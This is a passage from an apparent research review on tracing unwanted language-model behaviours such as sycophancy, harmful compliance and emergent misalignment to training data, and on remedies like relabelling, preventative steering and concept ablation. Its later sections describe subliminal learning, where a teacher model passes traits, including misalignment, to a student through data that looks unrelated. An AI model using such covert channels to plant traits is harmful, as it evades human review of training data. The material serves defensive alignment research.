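It is less clear that preference training produced the behaviour by shifting activations along this vector. The steered model responded harmfully almost four times as often as the preference-trained model, so steering may have shifted the activations much further than training did. A closer test would measure the shift from preference training and add only that much of the vector. Subtracting the vector from the later checkpoint's activations would show whether the behaviour depends on it.

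Xiao and Aranguri also checked whether the two checkpoints represent harmful responses in similar ways. The cosine similarity between their activations was 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the layer. This makes it more plausible that a vector from the earlier checkpoint keeps its meaning in the later one. But activations for different texts often share a large common component, which can keep the similarity high even when a particular direction has changed.

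### Whether SAE features are stable

If an explanation names an SAE feature that a second SAE trained on the same activations lacks, the explanation depends partly on the first SAE's random seed. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) notes that SAEs with different random seeds can learn substantially different features, citing a paper by Paulo and Belrose and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) by Leask and colleagues. The 2026 paper also warns that automatic methods can produce plausible descriptions even for random features, so a sensible label does not show that a feature is reproducible.

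The number of features that recur depends heavily on the SAE's settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) varied k, which controls how many features are active at once. After training on a billion tokens, about 64% of features were stable across seeds with k = 64 and 56% with k = 128, but almost none with k = 256. Six statistics from a single SAE predicted which features would be stable, scoring 0.869 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Developers may therefore be able to spot unstable features without training several SAEs.

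The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. An SAE has two vectors for each feature, one that detects it and one that writes it back into the reconstruction. The researchers paired the features of the two SAEs twice, once by each kind of vector. They counted a feature as having a consistent counterpart if both pairings agreed, and as a strict match if both cosine similarities were also at least 0.7. The results for two types of SAE on Gemma-2-2B were:

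| SAE type | Training tokens | Consistent counterpart (%) | Strict match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.15 | 28.42 |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.06 | 41.13 |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.28 | 47.26 |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.61 | 2.20 |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.15 | 16.94 |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.47 | 28.86 |

By 25 to 50 million tokens, the SAEs reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that an SAE has found reproducible features. Even when a feature has a consistent counterpart in another SAE, the two may respond to different things. In one pair with moderate similarity, the smaller SAE's feature responded to words about cancer and medical research, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

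The experiment may even overstate the agreement between independent SAEs. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the feature had the same index number in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely by chance and suggests that both SAEs started from the same random values.

The unstable features are more orderly than these figures suggest. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* finds that they contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that do recur across SAEs. Two SAEs may divide the same few dimensions into different features. Developers could therefore attribute a behaviour to the subspace that several related features span. They could check the result by repeating the attribution with a second SAE. If the same training examples rank highest, the differences between the features matter little.

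Even a stable feature can miss many of the texts it seems to describe. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model texts that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. They defined sensitivity as the share of new texts that activate the feature. In a sparse autoencoder with about a million features, they found 1,347 that were easy to interpret. Of these, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 with 0.2 or less.

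People who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The failures were therefore not simply due to bad imitation. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew wider. One known cause is that a broad feature, such as "mathematics", stops responding when a narrower one, such as "algebra", is active.

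Low sensitivity is a particular problem when developers use features to group training data, as Kowal's team did. If a flattery feature has a sensitivity of 0.5, about half the flattering examples fall outside its group. Removing the group would leave those examples in place, and developers who saw little change might wrongly conclude that flattering examples did not cause the behaviour.

### Planted causes

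Researchers can test whether a method finds the right data by adding examples with known labels to a training set, training a model on it, and checking whether the method ranks those examples near the top. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for language models. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and confirmed that models trained on the mixture behaved less safely. In a harder version, the ordinary data also included safe replies to harmful requests, such as refusals.

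They compared attribution methods with classifiers that judge only the text. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three sources of unsafe examples. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one less than 0.01:

| Method | Without added refusals | With added refusals |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (text classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama Guard 3 (text classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
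| Activation similarity, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| EK-FAC, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |

Activation similarity identified unsafe replies almost perfectly until the data included refusals. It apparently matched examples by subject, which is the same for unsafe replies and refusals. Mistaking refusals for unsafe replies is dangerous when cleaning a dataset, because refusals teach the model the opposite behaviour and deleting them could make it less safe.

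The classifiers' success shows a weakness of planted tests. WildGuard has no access to the trained model, so it cannot measure what the model learned from any example. It does well because the unsafe examples are recognisable from their text. A method can therefore score well on such a test by recognising harmful writing, without tracing the causes of the model's behaviour.

Jiao's team addressed this problem in a task about facts by replacing names in the supporting examples with related but wrong ones, such as Microsoft with Google, so that matching words helped less. With Llama-3.1-8B, a keyword search then found 31% of the supporting examples in its top 50, compared with 63% for gradient similarity. The team concludes that attribution methods consistently beat the baselines on this task, but activation similarity, which they count as a baseline, also found 63%.

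Planted labels also record only what the researchers added, which may not have affected the model. Ley and colleagues flipped some training labels at random and checked whether each method gave the mislabelled examples low scores. TRAK did about as well as chance on most datasets, possibly because they were limited to ten models for it. But even a perfect result would show only that the method finds wrong labels, some of which may not have affected the model.

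None of these planted causes resembles a diffuse one. Jiao's unsafe examples made up less than 1% of the data and were openly unsafe. A closer match would be slight flattery spread over thousands of replies on many subjects, with each reply able to pass as ordinary. Text classifiers would then have much less evidence in the text to use, and researchers could test whether gradients or activations still helped.

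### Retraining on random subsets

Counterfactual retraining measures the effect of the data directly. Researchers change the data suspected of causing a behaviour, train again and compare the new model's behaviour with what the explanation predicted. If they also measure the concept in the new model, they can tell whether the data changed it. But each run tests only one change, and a method that correctly predicts the effect of one change could be wrong about others.

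The linear datamodeling score, which Park and colleagues introduced with TRAK in 2023, tests many changes at once. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, usually half of it each time, and train models on each subset. If τ(z) is a method's estimate of how much example z raises a model output f, then

predicted output for subset S = sum over z in S of τ(z)

actual output for subset S = average of f over several models trained on S

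The score is the rank correlation between the two across the subsets, averaged over many test outputs. A score of 1 means the method puts the subsets in the right order every time. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reports a score of 0.464 for EK-FAC on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, even with EK-FAC's estimates averaged over ten models.

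Low scores do not always mean that the estimates are bad, because training runs also differ by chance. Let λ be the variance of the output between runs on the same subset, divided by the variance of the average output between subsets. With R runs per subset, the expected correlation is approximately

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

Vary and colleagues estimated λ at 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for a fine-tuned BERT model. With one run per subset, even a perfect method would score only about 0.48 on the image classifier. To address this, they train at least two models on each subset, estimate the noise from how much the models differ, and correct for it. This reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer runs.

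Using few subsets also biases the rank correlation, usually towards zero. With a correction for this bias, 32 subsets gave as accurate a result as 96 without it. The computation is still considerable. To check their corrections on the image classifier, Vary's team trained 12,000 models, 40 on each of 300 subsets.

Testing an explanation by removing data and retraining is harder in reinforcement learning, because removing data changes the model and therefore the responses it generates later. *RL-IF* (2026), which trains simulated robots, removed 100 random sets of 4,096 records and retrained 32 times for each set. The effect of removing a single record was too small to measure reliably.

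### Why random subsets miss diffuse causes

The score has a deeper problem with diffuse causes, because random subsets all contain nearly the same amount of them. Take the invented case from earlier, in which 20,000 of 200,000 examples each add 0.001 percentage points to the rate of sycophantic answers. The number of these examples in a random half has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of

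√(100,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 67

The first factor is the size of the subset. The next two are the shares of examples that do and do not contribute, and the last corrects for drawing half the data without replacement. The rate of sycophancy therefore varies by only about 0.067 points between subsets, although the examples together account for 20 points.

If the evaluation has an independent standard error of 0.5 points in each run, λ is (0.5 / 0.067)², or about 56, before we count any randomness in training. The table gives the correlation that a perfect method could expect, calculated from the formula above:

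| Setting | λ | 1 run per subset | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Image classifier | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Invented diffuse cause | 56 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.51 |

Correcting for noise would be impractical in the diffuse case. The correction subtracts the noise from the total variance, but almost all the variance here is noise, and estimating the small remainder would take many thousands of subsets. *Integrated Influence* (2025) describes a related difficulty in a simple regression. When the training data contained little noise, models trained on different random subsets performed similarly, and the differences in score between attribution methods were less clear.

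Including or excluding whole groups of examples solves this problem. Suppose the developers divide the 200,000 examples into 20 equal groups, and the sycophantic examples fill two of them. A random choice of ten groups contains neither, one or both of these two. The rate then varies with a standard deviation of about 6.9 points, roughly 100 times as much as before, and one run per subset is enough to detect the variation.

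This works only if the groups separate the examples that cause the behaviour from the rest. If the sycophantic examples were spread evenly over the 20 groups, every choice of ten would contain about 10,000 of them again. Ley and colleagues saw a similar effect. When they formed groups of 64 examples at random, even the most important groups were about half helpful and half harmful examples. Their most important group of examples with similar gradients contained only helpful ones. A test should therefore try several groupings, such as by source, subject and concept.

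*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) applies the score to groups and points out that it cannot represent joint effects, such as the 11 shared points in the flattery example, because it adds up one number per group. With few groups, researchers can predict the result for each combination directly. Twelve groups, for instance, have only 220 combinations of three.

### Randomness between training runs

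Most developers of language models cannot afford hundreds of runs, and may retrain only once for each change. The random controls for OLMo 2 show how misleading a single run can be. After removing random preference pairs, Xiao and Aranguri measured these rates of harmful responses, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Random pairs removed | Harmful responses (%) | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 6.78 | 6.32 to 7.24 |
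| 12,000 | 8.18 | 7.69 to 8.67 |
| 30,000 | 6.67 | 6.22 to 7.12 |

The interval for 12,000 pairs does not overlap the other two. Removing more pairs did not steadily raise or lower the rate, so the most likely explanation is chance differences between training runs, which the intervals do not cover.

The three rates have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. If that is typical, two single runs could easily differ by 2.3 points by chance. Three values give only a rough estimate of the noise, and it may be smaller when the behaviour is rarer. Removing the 30,000 pairs that ranked highest by activations lowered the rate by 4.8 points, which is well above 2.3, but the advantage of 0.75 points over the LLM judge's ranking could easily be due to chance.

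A control is even more important for switching labels than for removing pairs, because switching 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate of harmful responses to 4.96%. Compared with that control, switching the pairs ranked highest by activations reduced harmful responses by 67%, not 78%.

Other measurements support the idea that contradictory labels weaken preference training in general. Random switching lowered the model's GSM8K score from 72.5% to 68.5% and raised its rate of refusing harmless prompts from 6.8% to 10.8%. Both figures moved towards their values before preference training, which were 53.8% and 14.4%.

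DATE-LM also shows why data selection methods should be compared with several random selections. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on three random selections of instruction data and on selections made by five methods. The random selections scored 59.1 to 60.1% on GSM8K, and the best method scored 60.2%. If they had used only the random selection that scored 59.1%, the best method would have appeared to gain 1.1 points.

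Averages over training runs can also hide variation between runs that matters to developers. Suppose one dataset produces a model that flatters users 8% of the time in every run, while another produces no flattery in nine runs out of ten and a rate of 80% in the tenth. Both average 8%, but a developer who trains only one model faces very different risks with each dataset. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proposes predicting how the data changes the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. This can identify training examples that greatly change the distribution without changing its mean.

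Developers who investigate a flaw usually want to know about one particular model. *MAGIC* (2025) points out that standard methods instead predict how new models would behave on average. It proposes fixing all the randomness in training, so that the model's output changes only when the weights on the training examples change. Chen's experiments on induction heads came close to this by keeping the data in its original order. A result for one fixed run is less noisy, but may not hold for the next model developers train.

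Sometimes only the final model is available. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) suggests training that model further, once on the full dataset and once without the example in question, then repeating both runs to average out randomness. The difference shows how sensitive the final model is to the example, but not how much the example contributed in the original training.

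### A design for a stronger test

Suppose developers suspect that the 20,000 examples in the invented case make the model sycophantic, and 30% of its answers are currently sycophantic. Before retraining, they should write down what they expect. If the effects add up, removing 5,000, 10,000 or all 20,000 examples should lower the rate to about 25%, 20% or 10%. If the examples can substitute for one another, the rate should stay near 30% at first and fall only when most of them are gone. Developers can tell these cases apart by testing several amounts, but not from a single small removal.

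Each removal needs a control that removes the same number of other examples. These should match the suspect examples in subject, length and source, so that the main difference is the concept. If the suspect examples are mostly feedback on users' work, a random control would not show whether the effect came from removing flattery or just from removing that kind of request.

The developers should also repeat each run with different random seeds. If runs vary by 0.8 points, as they seemed to for OLMo 2, three runs of each kind give a standard error of about 0.65 points for the difference between two averages. That is small enough to detect the expected fall of 5 points from the smallest removal. Three sizes of removal, with a control for each, would take 18 runs, plus three on the unchanged data. If this is too many, testing fewer sizes would be better than dropping the controls or repeats.

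The final evaluation should use prompts that played no part in finding the direction, choosing the layer or ranking the data, and should include subjects that the developers have not used before. Xiao and Aranguri built their vector from prompts written by a language model, then evaluated the retrained models on requests from real users. However, they used GPT-5-mini both to choose the prompts for the vector and to judge the final responses, so any bias in its judgements could affect both steps. They checked its judgements against human labels, which reduces this concern.

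In every retrained model, the developers should measure the concept as well as the behaviour. They may need to find the direction again in each one, because it can move during training. Comparing the changes with those in the controls helps to locate an error in the explanation:

| Concept, relative to control | Sycophancy, relative to control | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | Lower | The results fit all three claims |
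| Weaker | Unchanged | The concept does not drive the behaviour, or something else compensates |
| Unchanged | Lower | The data matters, but not through this concept |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The data has little effect, or other examples replace it |

Finally, the developers should compare their method with one that takes less compute and uses only the text of the examples. They could ask a language model to pick the 20,000 most flattering examples, remove those instead and retrain three more times. If sycophancy falls just as much, the concept may still explain the behaviour, but the developers did not need the concept to find the data.

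## What can be changed once a cause is identified

The remedies open to developers depend on what an explanation names:

| The explanation names | Developers can | This requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single examples | Delete, relabel or rewrite them | Retraining | No measurable effect if the cause is diffuse |
| A group of examples | Drop the source or reduce its share | Retraining, and records of where the data came from | Losing the group's good examples |
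| A concept direction | Add or remove the concept during training | Access to activations during training | Changing other behaviour, or blocking useful learning |
| A training stage | Remove a reward, change the data or stop earlier | Repeating that stage and every later one | Losing other things the stage taught |

A direction in the parameters, such as one of Rosser's atoms, also lets developers edit the finished model without retraining it.

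### Deleting and relabelling examples

Xiao and Aranguri tested whether their changes to OLMo 2's preference data damaged the model's abilities. Besides GSM8K, they used IFEval, a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, and counted how often each model refused harmless prompts. The table shows the results of changing 30,000 pairs:

| Change to the data | GSM8K (%) | IFEval (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
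|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 70.9 | 6.8 |
| Random pairs removed | 72.0 | 70.6 | 8.8 |
| Pairs ranked highest by activations removed | 72.9 | 71.7 | 9.2 |
| Random pairs switched | 68.5 | 73.5 | 10.8 |
| Pairs ranked highest by activations switched | 68.2 | 73.7 | 11.2 |

Removing pairs left performance on mathematics and instruction following about the same. Switching their labels lowered the GSM8K score by about 4 points when the pairs were chosen using activations, by an LLM judge or at random, and by 3 points when they were chosen using LESS. The drop therefore comes from the switching itself. A plausible reason is that GPT-4o had graded the accepted response highest, so switching a correct label teaches the model to prefer a worse answer.

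The refusal figures are harder to interpret. All 24 models that Xiao and Aranguri retrained with these four rankings refused more harmless prompts than the original model did, even after random removals. The original model's figure may have been low by chance, or the retraining may have differed slightly from the original run. The standard errors, at almost 2 points, are too large to tell from these figures which change was safest.

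With the activation ranking, switching the labels instead of removing the pairs lowered the rate of harmful responses by a further 1.2 points but also lowered the mathematics score by almost 5 points. Developers might avoid much of this loss by switching only the pairs that someone has confirmed are mislabelled and deleting the other selected pairs. Xiao and Aranguri did not test this, because they switched every selected pair, whether or not its label was wrong.

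### Adding the unwanted concept during training

Preventative steering, which the persona vectors team also proposed, leaves the data alone. During fine-tuning, developers add the vector v for an unwanted trait to the model's activations a, with a coefficient c that sets the strength:

activation during training = a + c · v

Developers stop adding the vector when training ends. As a simplified example, suppose that a model's activations have a strength of 2 along a sycophancy direction, and that a strength of 5 fits the fine-tuning data best. Ordinary training would raise the model's own strength to 5. If developers add 3 throughout training, the total is already 5 and the model's own strength stays at 2. If they add 4, training lowers the model's own strength to 1 to compensate.

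Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, tested the method on hallucination caused by teaching a model new facts. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each reworded as 20 conversations. This raised its accuracy on the facts from 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more on other questions. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level and left accuracy on the new facts at 79%. Subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned model while it generated responses reduced hallucination just as much, but accuracy fell to 37%. The subtraction also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while preventative steering preserved them.

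When Chen and Arditi steered the model while training it on harmless medical data, its sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero. The simplified case also predicts this drop. If the harmless data fits best at the model's existing strength of 2, adding 3 during training pushes the model's own strength down to −1, so that the total stays at 2.

In an independent test, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four kinds of subtly harmful data. They wanted to prevent misalignment on unrelated questions without preventing the model from learning the task itself, even when that task was to give bad advice. They compared steering along an "evil" vector with several alternatives, including a method of their own that mixes in 5% of carefully chosen safe data. The table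 gives the percentage of misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuning data | General questions: no defence | Steering | Safe data | Same domain: no defence | Steering | Safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 51.3 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 3.9 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 29.7 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.2 | 18.2 |

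Steering reduced misalignment on general questions by 96.6% on average. As intended, the model trained on code still wrote insecure code but no longer misbehaved elsewhere. On the other three datasets, the model also learned much less of the bad advice, which shows that steering can block learning of the task itself. A developer who wants none of the bad advice would welcome this. It may happen because bad advice has more in common with the "evil" vector, so the vector supplied part of what the model would otherwise have learned.

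Steering did not reduce learning on two harmless supervised tasks, arithmetic with redefined symbols and questions in Faroese, but it did in reinforcement learning. Without steering, training raised the GSM8K accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model from 66% to 91%. With a steering coefficient of 1, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with the coefficient of 5 used in the main experiments, it fell to 38%. This is probably because the model learns from its own responses in reinforcement learning, so a vector that makes those responses worse also makes the training data worse.

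A steering vector can also affect behaviour that developers did not mean to change. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models to be sycophantic or to hallucinate, with different strengths of preventative steering. MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points as they changed the strength. But on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, steering against hallucination greatly reduced the rate at which the models complied:

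| Model | Hallucination, strongest steering (%) | Harmful compliance, no steering (%) | Harmful compliance, strongest steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

The vector changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination. This may be partly because the hallucination data had itself weakened refusals, and steering mostly prevented that damage. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of the requests after training on this data, but only 8% after training on the sycophancy data. Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects on safety. In Llama, compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on another set of unsafe prompts fell.

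Tang's team also found that steering only partly suppressed the target traits, whereas Chen and Arditi had reduced hallucination to its original level. Tang's team steered one layer and used data designed to teach the trait, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer. Either difference could explain the weaker suppression. Each of Tang's results comes from a single training run.

### Removing the concept during training

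If a direction causes misalignment, subtracting it during training would strengthen it in the simplified case. When 3 is subtracted, training has to raise the model's own strength along that direction to 8 to fit the data, and the model keeps that strength once the subtraction stops.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, and about 24% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they steered it away from a misalignment direction during training, the figure rose to about 50%, while steering with random vectors of the same size gave 15.5 to 19.4%. All three training seeds showed the same pattern, so a developer who identifies the right direction can still make the model worse by steering with the wrong sign.

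Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes the concept in a different way. For a direction v of length 1, it replaces each activation during training with

a − (v · a)v

Projecting out the direction v during training sets the activation's component along v to zero, whatever its original size. If the model increases that component, the projection removes the increase too, so the increase doesn't lower the loss. If developers subtract a fixed vector instead, increasing the component can still lower the loss. Developers switch off the projection after training.

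Casademunt's team found candidate directions with SAEs or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. Drake and Eberstadt cite a roughly tenfold reduction in emergent misalignment from insecure code for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with principal components, and a sixfold reduction for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that the method achieves a better trade-off on both models, but notes that it has not been tested on other model families or sizes. It also objects that the method needs a new SAE for each model and people to interpret the features. The results with principal components weaken the objection about SAEs because they didn't require one, but someone still has to decide which directions represent the unwanted concept.

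Drake and Eberstadt argue that removing a direction works when the training data is covertly harmful, such as insecure code, but can backfire when it is openly harmful, such as bad medical advice. They suggest that openly harmful data produces misalignment through many changes to the weights, only some of which lie along the direction. But their medical experiment subtracted a vector, so it does not show that projecting the direction out would also backfire.

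### Remedies that do not need a direction

Kaczér's team mixed in safe data, which reduced misalignment by 94.3% on average without preventing the model from learning the narrow task. They compared each candidate example's loss under an aligned model and several misaligned ones, and chose examples to which the misaligned models assigned much lower probability. None of the misaligned models had trained on the dataset under test, so the method did not require finding the harmful examples or knowing their subject. The team also removed refusals, because adding many of them made the model's answers less coherent. Steering still produced more coherent answers than mixing in safe data. Every score for the four harmful datasets comes from a single run.

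Inoculation prompting describes the trait in words instead of adding a vector. Kaczér's team trained the model with the system prompt "You are an evil, malicious assistant", then removed it for evaluation. This reduced misalignment on general questions by only 32 to 52% in the 7-billion-parameter model, though it worked better in a 32-billion-parameter one. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that such fixes can hide misalignment instead of preventing it. When inoculated models received the same prompt during evaluation, they could show stronger unwanted traits than models trained without it. The paper did not test preventative steering, so steered models might also misbehave in contexts that resemble their training. Evaluations should therefore include such contexts.

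*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* recommends stopping fine-tuning early, which changes the length of a stage instead of its data. Developers can do this without access to the model's weights, so it also works for models they can only fine-tune through a company's service. But it only helps if the model learns the useful task before it becomes misaligned. When the unwanted behaviour comes from a specific reward, as with OpenAI's goblins, removing the reward addresses the cause more directly.

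### Traits that spread through unrelated data

Deleting examples by their meaning assumes that the harmful ones are recognisable. The strongest evidence against this assumption is subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. In their experiments, a "teacher" model with a trait, such as a love of owls, writes responses about something unrelated. A "student" model starts as a copy of the same model without the trait. It then trains on the teacher's responses and acquires the trait.

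Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, repeated the experiment with lists of numbers. They used a system prompt to give a teacher model a favourite animal, then asked it to continue short sequences. They kept 30,000 responses that contained only positive whole numbers below 1,000. After training on these, student models based on Llama-3.1-8B almost always named the teacher's animal as their favourite, which nobody could have predicted from reading the numbers.

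The effect depends on the teacher and student sharing their initial weights. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that the student has parameters θ and the teacher has θ + δ, where δ is small. For a given input, let D be the matrix of rates at which the model's outputs change with its parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Dδ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared difference, with learning rate η, its parameters move by

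η · DᵀDδ

The dot product of this step with δ is η‖Dδ‖², which cannot be negative. Training on the teacher's outputs therefore never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. If the two models start from unrelated weights, their outputs no longer differ by Dδ and the argument fails.

Cloud's team proved a result of this kind, but it covers only one small training step and does not predict how much of a trait the student will acquire. It also does not directly cover a teacher whose trait comes from a system prompt, because that teacher has the same parameters as the student.

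The strength of the effect varies a great deal. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) found it in lists of names and minerals, reasoning about everyday questions and summaries of news stories. The summaries passed on a preference for whales almost every time, but did not pass on a preference for giraffes. These preferences are harmless, but Cloud's team also transmitted misalignment in this way.

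Developers can identify the problem from the data's source, even when its content looks normal. If they know which model wrote each example, they can avoid training on outputs from a suspect model that shares the student's starting weights. Rewriting the examples may also help, since Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the responses destroys the effect.

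### Looking for a hidden trait

Hadley and Gultepe tested whether activations or gradients could reveal the trait before any training on the suspect data. They collected both from the original model as it read the teacher's numbers. The activations showed no sign of the teacher's preferred animal. The gradients revealed the preference when it came from a steering vector, because their average pointed partly in that vector's direction. This signal was weaker in Llama than in Gemma, and it disappeared when the preference came from a system prompt.

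Even the successful test compared the gradients with a list of known animal vectors. Hadley and Gultepe say they would probably not have identified the animals without that list. The failure of activations also limits the projection scores described earlier.

Another approach uses the probabilities a model assigns to the data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) introduces SALVE, which searches sentence by sentence for a description of the hidden trait, guided by the loss on the dataset. When the researchers mixed the teacher's data with unrelated data, SALVE identified the trait whenever the mixture could still change a student. Such methods may sometimes find a related trait instead of the original one. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's log-probability for "green" more than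 for "emerald".

Egan's team instead looked for the trait in changes to the weights. They trained the same model separately on several datasets from one teacher, which gave one weight update per dataset. The tasks differed, but the trait was the same, so the trait should appear about equally in every update. If Δ̄ is the average update and S is the matrix of how the updates vary between datasets, their estimate of the trait's direction is

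û = S⁻¹Δ̄, scaled to length 1

Multiplying the average by S⁻¹ favours consistent directions over merely large ones. If the directions vary independently, this divides the average along each direction by its variance. An ability with an average of 5 and a variance of 4 scores 1.25, while a trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100.

The team estimated the direction from nine datasets and removed it from the update for a tenth. In every case, they found a strength of removal that eliminated the preference without harming the task. Subtracting the direction several times over also helped to identify the trait, because the model then mentioned the animal even in answers to unrelated questions. It is not obvious why subtracting so much would bring the animal back, so the direction may not simply run from disliking the animal to liking it.

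The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA. The same system prompt produced the trait in all ten datasets, which favours a method that relies on consistency. Still, the evidence shows that developers may be able to remove a cause that no one can find by reading the data.

### When single examples are enough

Single examples have a practical advantage over directions because people can read and check them. Xiao and Aranguri found the mislabelled pairs in OLMo 2's data by reading the top-ranked ones. A wrong label is worth correcting even if the attribution method overestimated its effect. Readers may also notice that the grader is at fault, which they could not learn from a steering vector.

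Deleting bad training examples can also have a longer-lasting effect than steering, because every later model trained on the dataset benefits. A steering vector is specific to one model, so developers would need to extract and test a new one for the next model.

These advantages matter most when the cause is concentrated in a small part of the data. For OLMo 2, deleting the 3,000 pairs that the LLM judge ranked highest, less than 1% of the dataset, cut harmful responses by more than half. Deleting the top 30,000 brought no further benefit. At a minute per pair, one person could read the shorter list in 50 hours, while the longer one would take 500.

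Deletion can work equally well in emergent misalignment experiments. Half of the examples in the datasets that Kowal and colleagues used were plainly bad, and a developer who found them could discard them and keep the rest. Preventative steering is more useful when the bad examples also contain something worth learning. For example, deleting the conversations that increased hallucination would also have deleted Chen and Arditi's new facts.
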